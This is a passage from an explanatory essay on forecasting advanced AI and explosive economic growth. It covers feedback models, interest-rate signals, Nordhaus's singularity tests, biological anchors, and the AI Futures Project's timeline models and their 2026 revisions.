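Alone, neither sector could sustain an acceleration, because 0.5 and 0.8 are both below 1. Now give software an extra gain of 1% and follow its effects around the network. In the first round, software gains 0.5% and hardware 0.4%. In the second, software gains 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.53%, and so on:

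| Round | Gain in software | Gain in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.53% | 0.52% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| 4 | 0.75% | 0.75% |

After a few rounds, every gain is 1.2 times the one before. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, and it would be the same if the first gain had been in hardware. To find it without following the rounds, solve

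(0.5 − x)·(0.8 − x) − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0

The solutions are 1.2 and 0.1. The larger one is the dominant eigenvalue, and growth is explosive if that eigenvalue exceeds 1. If better hardware helped software by 0.2% instead of 0.7%, the dominant eigenvalue would be 0.97 and the gains would fade. With a single, fully automated sector, the matrix has one entry, r, so this becomes the familiar test of whether r exceeds 1.

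Software's gain halved in the first round, so someone who tracked only software might have concluded that the feedback was too weak.

Investment adds another feedback loop, since higher output pays for more chips and research, which raise output again. The technological and economic loops together can therefore cross the threshold even when the technological loop alone falls just short of it.

Using past estimates of the returns to research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to meet the condition for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the steady growth rate. The last few percentage points matter so much because feedback amplifies gains most strongly just below the threshold.

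Automating hardware research does the most to bring on explosive growth, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly than those of other sectors. Automating a task there has about ten times the effect of automating a task in goods production.

In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output reaches a singularity within six years. The six years start once software research is fully automated, so the simulation doesn't give a calendar date. It also leaves out bottlenecks, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, which means plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work indefinitely.

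That assumption is hard to accept. Machines took over far more than 13% of the work people did in 1900, and growth did not explode, although those machines did little research. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that when tasks are harder to substitute for one another, each additional AI worker is less useful than the last and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, though fast enough automation could still overcome them.

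Long generation times are another difficulty, because a feedback loop that runs through new chip factories takes years to complete. Even in the network model, an economy only slightly above the threshold may take many decades to reach infinity. Cunningham and colleagues list an empirical estimate of the acceleration condition with economic feedback as work still to be done.

### What interest rates imply

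A forecaster can look at what investors already expect instead of modelling AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that expecting transformative AI should push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save.

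The standard formula is

real interest rate = ρ + θ·g

where ρ measures impatience, including the chance of not living to spend the money, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and g at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two points through ρ. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon.

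In *Leading Indicators for TAI, Conditions for the Singularity, and Tax Policy*, Benzell and Fradkin interview Halperin, who trusts this signal because bond traders lose money when they are wrong and so have a strong incentive to use what they know. He complains that there is no good long-term betting market on advanced AI. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus average people's opinions without making them bet money, and the best market he knew of was on whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

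However, the signal is faint unless investors think transformation is likely. Take a 30-year bond, and suppose there is some chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% after ten years. With the same ρ and θ, the formula implies these real yields:

| Chance of the jump | Yield on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The bond pays out either in an ordinary world or in one so rich that the payment hardly matters. Its price therefore depends almost entirely on the ordinary world, and a 10% chance of the rich one raises the yield by only about a third of a percentage point. Changes in government borrowing could easily hide an increase that small. Low rates are good evidence against a widespread belief that transformation is near-certain, but only weak evidence about whether investors give it a 10% chance.

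The formula also assumes that savers share in the growth. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would lower rates. And a trader who expects rapid progress may prefer to buy shares in chip makers, which would leave bond prices unchanged.

High interest rates are ambiguous too. Advisor Perspectives (June 2026) interpreted high yields on long-term bonds as a sign that the market expected AI to raise productivity, though its commentators were unsure that AI would. FitzGerald attributes part of the rise in government borrowing costs to technology companies' borrowing for data centres. On his account, that borrowing would raise rates even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

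In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at US bond yields around the releases of major models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the framework above, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

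This result counts against the view that each release is a step towards explosive growth, but the test has weaknesses. It covers few major releases, and central-bank decisions and economic data moved yields in the same weeks. Traders may also have known roughly what was coming, in which case the reaction reflects only whether a model was better or worse than expected. A good model that fell short of the rumours would lower yields even if investors still expected a great deal from AI.

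### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics. He considered an economy in which information technology improves much faster than everything else. That alone doesn't guarantee faster overall growth, because the slow sectors may come to dominate spending as the fast ones get cheaper.

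The outcome again depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves while computing is a small part of the economy. With an elasticity of 2, people buy four times as much, and computing's share of spending doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 41% more, and computing's share falls by 29%. Growth accelerates towards the pace of the fast sector only in the first case.

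Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to production, where computers and other capital might replace workers. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be growing faster relative to output and taking a rising share of income, and information technology should be a growing part of the capital stock. He found that most of these trends were absent. The others were so gradual that they would take many decades to reach the threshold, so he concluded that a singularity was not near.

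Nordhaus's data predate the current boom, and some of the signs have since become harder to interpret. AI spending is a rapidly growing share of GDP, as a singularity would require. But *The tension between AI and productivity*, which builds on Nordhaus's analysis, points out that this spending could either accelerate growth or absorb capital without raising productivity, ending in an "AI winter". The rise since 2019 comes largely from companies building data centres ahead of demand, whereas Nordhaus's test concerns what customers choose to buy as prices fall.

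The building boom also raises GDP before AI has made anyone more productive. FitzGerald cites an estimate that data-centre investment will add 1.2% to US GDP in 2028. The effect was still small in the second quarter of 2025. The Overshoot calculates that GDP was 0.2% to 0.3% larger that quarter than if spending on data centres and computing equipment had kept to its earlier trend, although it suggests that official figures miss some of the investment.

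A more basic objection is that GDP may not register a singularity in technology. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technological progress could accelerate by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth. Part of the reason is that statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so a technology can improve much faster yet add less to measured growth if its share falls. If the output of a product that accounts for 1% of spending doubles in a year, it adds about 0.7 points to growth. If its output grows tenfold but its price falls so far that it accounts for only 0.1% of spending, it adds about 0.2 points.

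## How do full models turn trends and feedback into dates?

Full models combine trend lines, feedback equations and spending limits to forecast a date. Forecasters project inputs such as compute and staff, choose how much effective compute a milestone requires, and add a rule for how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself. Most of these numbers are uncertain, so forecasters give each one a range. A computer picks a value from every range, runs the equations forward in time until effective compute reaches the requirement, and records the date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

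### Requirements from biology

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the computation needed for training in a 2020 report known as "biological anchors". If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the first 30 years of a life (about a billion seconds) take 10²⁴ operations. All of evolution might have taken around 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted several anchors like these and estimated when a developer could afford the training run. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2050.

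xAI has since trained Grok 3 with several hundred times 10²⁴ operations and the economy looks much as it did, so one childhood was too low a bar for today's methods. Her biggest checkable error pushed the date the other way. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with Epoch AI's later estimates. She got spending and chip prices about right, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by 30% a year, and it has roughly tripled every year. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in 15 years at her rate and in under ten at Epoch AI's.

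Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept a compute requirement based on the brain but let AI help with research before reaching it. He split software and hardware research into many tasks and assumed AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks at 10³² operations and all of them at 10³⁶. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years without feedback. Feedback shortens this because each automated task adds to research effort.

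With Davidson's own settings, his model gave AGI in 2040. Compute and efficiency then grew faster than he expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that updating the model with the newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

That report comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The group is best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the co-authors began writing. By publication, they still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later.

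One of the group's models used a benchmark instead of the brain, extrapolating METR's time horizon to the length required for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can, much faster and more cheaply. With median settings, the model gave a date of September 2028 if the horizon grew exponentially, and January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last.

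The pseudonymous writer titotal criticized this model at length in 2025, mainly for its second curve, in which each doubling takes, for example, 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it starts. An AI that begins at 15 minutes reaches ten years of work after 41 months, and one that begins at 15 seconds reaches it after 45. On an ordinary exponential with a fixed five-month doubling time, starting sixty times lower would delay the date by two and a half years. The second curve's forecast therefore depends much more on its assumed shape than on how capable AI is today, and titotal pointed out that METR's few data points fit many shapes.

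AI Futures Project wrote in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of titotal's points had helped with the replacement model it was already building. The group defends modelling in general by arguing that forecasters weigh assumptions in their heads anyway, and equations let other people see them. I think that is right, and titotal's critique is a good example of the benefit.

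The replacement, published in December 2025, moved the median-settings date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes the five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker help from AI that has automated only part of research | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
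| Compute for experiments counted as an input | 1 year |

Hardly any of the five-year shift in the forecast came from news about AI itself. The largest contribution came partly from fixing mistakes in the old model. It didn't account for research getting harder over time, so an AI that doubled the pace of research would have kept it doubled forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI systems more capable than today's, but less capable than the superhuman coder, would help with research.

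### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The December model's main milestone is the automated coder. A leading company that had one would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

To estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires, the group simulates how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research without AI. It uses the simulation to plot METR's time horizons against effective compute instead of date. It then extends the trend to the horizon it thinks an automated coder needs and reads off the compute. The group models the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-curve, which it fits to an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and to full automation at the required compute.

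Nobody knows how long a time horizon to require. At 80% reliability, Kokotajlo chose a horizon of three years of human work, and Lifland chose about 125 years. These long horizons are meant to make up for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and a real job, which depends on unwritten knowledge. One reader of the announcement called both figures complete overkill and asked what a three-year horizon would mean, and whether the AI would need a manager's feedback along the way, as a person would.

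The other big choice is whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Lifland's group argues that some future AI will beat people at tasks of every length, which means an infinite horizon, so the curve must shoot upwards at some point. Another reader replied that this is a fact about the metric, and that the horizon could reach infinity sooner than expected without any change in the compute an automated coder needs. The group answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a model can replace programmers. That seems fair for a measured horizon, but less so for an extrapolated one.

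The two choices interact. This table starts from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025 and assumes the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the group's median in December. It leaves out feedback and any change in compute growth.

| Each doubling takes | To 1 year of work | To 3 years | To 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 5.6 years | 6.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 5% less time | 4.3 years | 4.6 years | 5.7 years |
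| 10% less time | 3.3 years | 3.5 years | 4.0 years |

The choice between 1 year and 125 years changes the date by eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and by more than three years if doubling times don't shrink.

### How feedback enters

The December model uses a version of the standard research equation. With a suitable choice of units, it is

dA/dt = Q·X·A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. X is the rate at which a company completes experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute. The elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.87, so unlimited coders would speed up research only up to a limit. The group's 90% range for that limit is a factor of 2 to 201.

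Q is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. The group assumes that a top human researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher does. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, starting with the weakest.

Feedback is weak at first. Under Lifland's settings, AI sped up software research by only 10% in December 2025. Once coding is automated, the shortage of compute limits X, and further acceleration depends mainly on Q. If each doubling of effective compute adds m doublings of taste, progress can accelerate through taste alone when m is greater than β. This is the condition that λ must exceed β, with taste in place of the number of researchers. Under Lifland's settings, m exceeds β in 38% of runs. In the median run, each doubling of the research speed-up would take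 20% longer than the last if only taste improved.

The group had no direct measurements of m, so it looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills and assumed that research taste would be similar. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste.

The date of the automated coder depends most on how fast doubling times shrink, the current doubling time and the required horizon. Kokotajlo's date moved from 2029 to 2034 when he switched to constant doubling times, then to 2030 when he also shortened the doubling time to four months. After that milestone, the growth of taste matters most. The group says many of its values are intuitive guesses. In December, Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's date, mainly to account for mistakes he might have missed and data shortages, and Kokotajlo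 added a year.

### The case for a plain straight line

Because full models rely on so many guesses, a straight trend line might forecast better. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one commenter argues that until AI is close to automating coding, extending a straight line over calendar time works better than a model that tries to allow for slower investment or easier doublings. The commenter gives the example of computer chips, where progress up to 2010 followed the calendar slightly more closely than it followed the industry's cumulative investment. Some things were getting harder and others easier, and the effects roughly cancelled. A forecaster in 1990 who modelled only a few of these effects could easily have made the forecast worse.

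Past AI forecasts give this some support. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared the brain's speed with the trend in computing and predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which is closer to current forecasts than Cotra's more elaborate forecast of 2050. But Hans Moravec had used the same crude method in 1988 and wrongly predicted AGI in 2010. He later moved the date to 2040, and it is too early to check that forecast or those of Kurzweil and Legg.

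Extrapolating a trend also requires choosing a slope. In January 2026, Cotra extended METR's long-run trend to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year and set her own median higher, at 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been estimated at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

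The commenter accepts that in the chip example, cumulative investment would probably have been a better guide than a trend line after 2010, when investment slowed. A trend line is therefore a good choice while compute and staff keep growing at their usual pace. That makes it more suitable for a milestone expected in 2028 than for one expected in 2035. It also can't show what happens once AI does a large share of the research, so forecasters need a model with feedback for that.

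### The revisions of 2026

These are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR's revised tasks showed a steeper trend, and new models stayed on it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That last change was a judgement about what the measure means, which the data did not require.

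By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simpler yardstick, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that this factor minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20:

time left = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

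This gives May 2028, but the date depends heavily on today's speed-up. METR's experiment early in the year found speed-ups as low as 1.04, though METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up factor of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027.

The group also extrapolated the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, speed-ups and revenue all led to similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. I would give this agreement little weight, because the same person guessed the parameters for all three.

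The largest revision came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of that speedup by November at less than 4%.

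The whole team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down. A company with such a system would choose it over the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The team reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
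|---|---|
| Keep only the model runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated research | late 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. At most a few per cent of the original runs can pass the filter, and those runs have the most extreme settings. A result to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence against the model, but filtering leaves its equations unchanged. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

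All four methods rely on evidence from one company. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and it would not be surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the old one. With AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, that would be a speed-up of 1.24, only slightly more than the 1.2 in the May condition. The productivity figures are even less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, an estimate METR got from informal polls and interviews.

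Some people accept METR's findings but not the new dates. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Naam rejects forecasts built on benchmarks altogether, because they imply that AI will do years-long tasks unaided next year, and company data on real work show no sign of this.

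### Why an expert panel says 2050

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts considered 80% likely. The experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or about 40%.

Some of the distance from 2027 comes from differing definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder replaces only programmers. Definitions also mattered in the survey of AI researchers, where the median for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues add that even with one definition, the wording of the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

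But the AI Futures Project also forecasts a milestone about as demanding as the panel's, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November its members gave this a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The panel gave its milestone a 40% chance by a date more than two decades later. Different definitions can't explain a gap that large. The panel answered before METR's assessment, and it was forecasting the real world, where governments or companies may slow progress, but its members also gave much less weight to recent trends.

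Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition, a model and data, but they still disagree considerably. In August, their median dates for the arrival of an automated coder were two years apart. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070.
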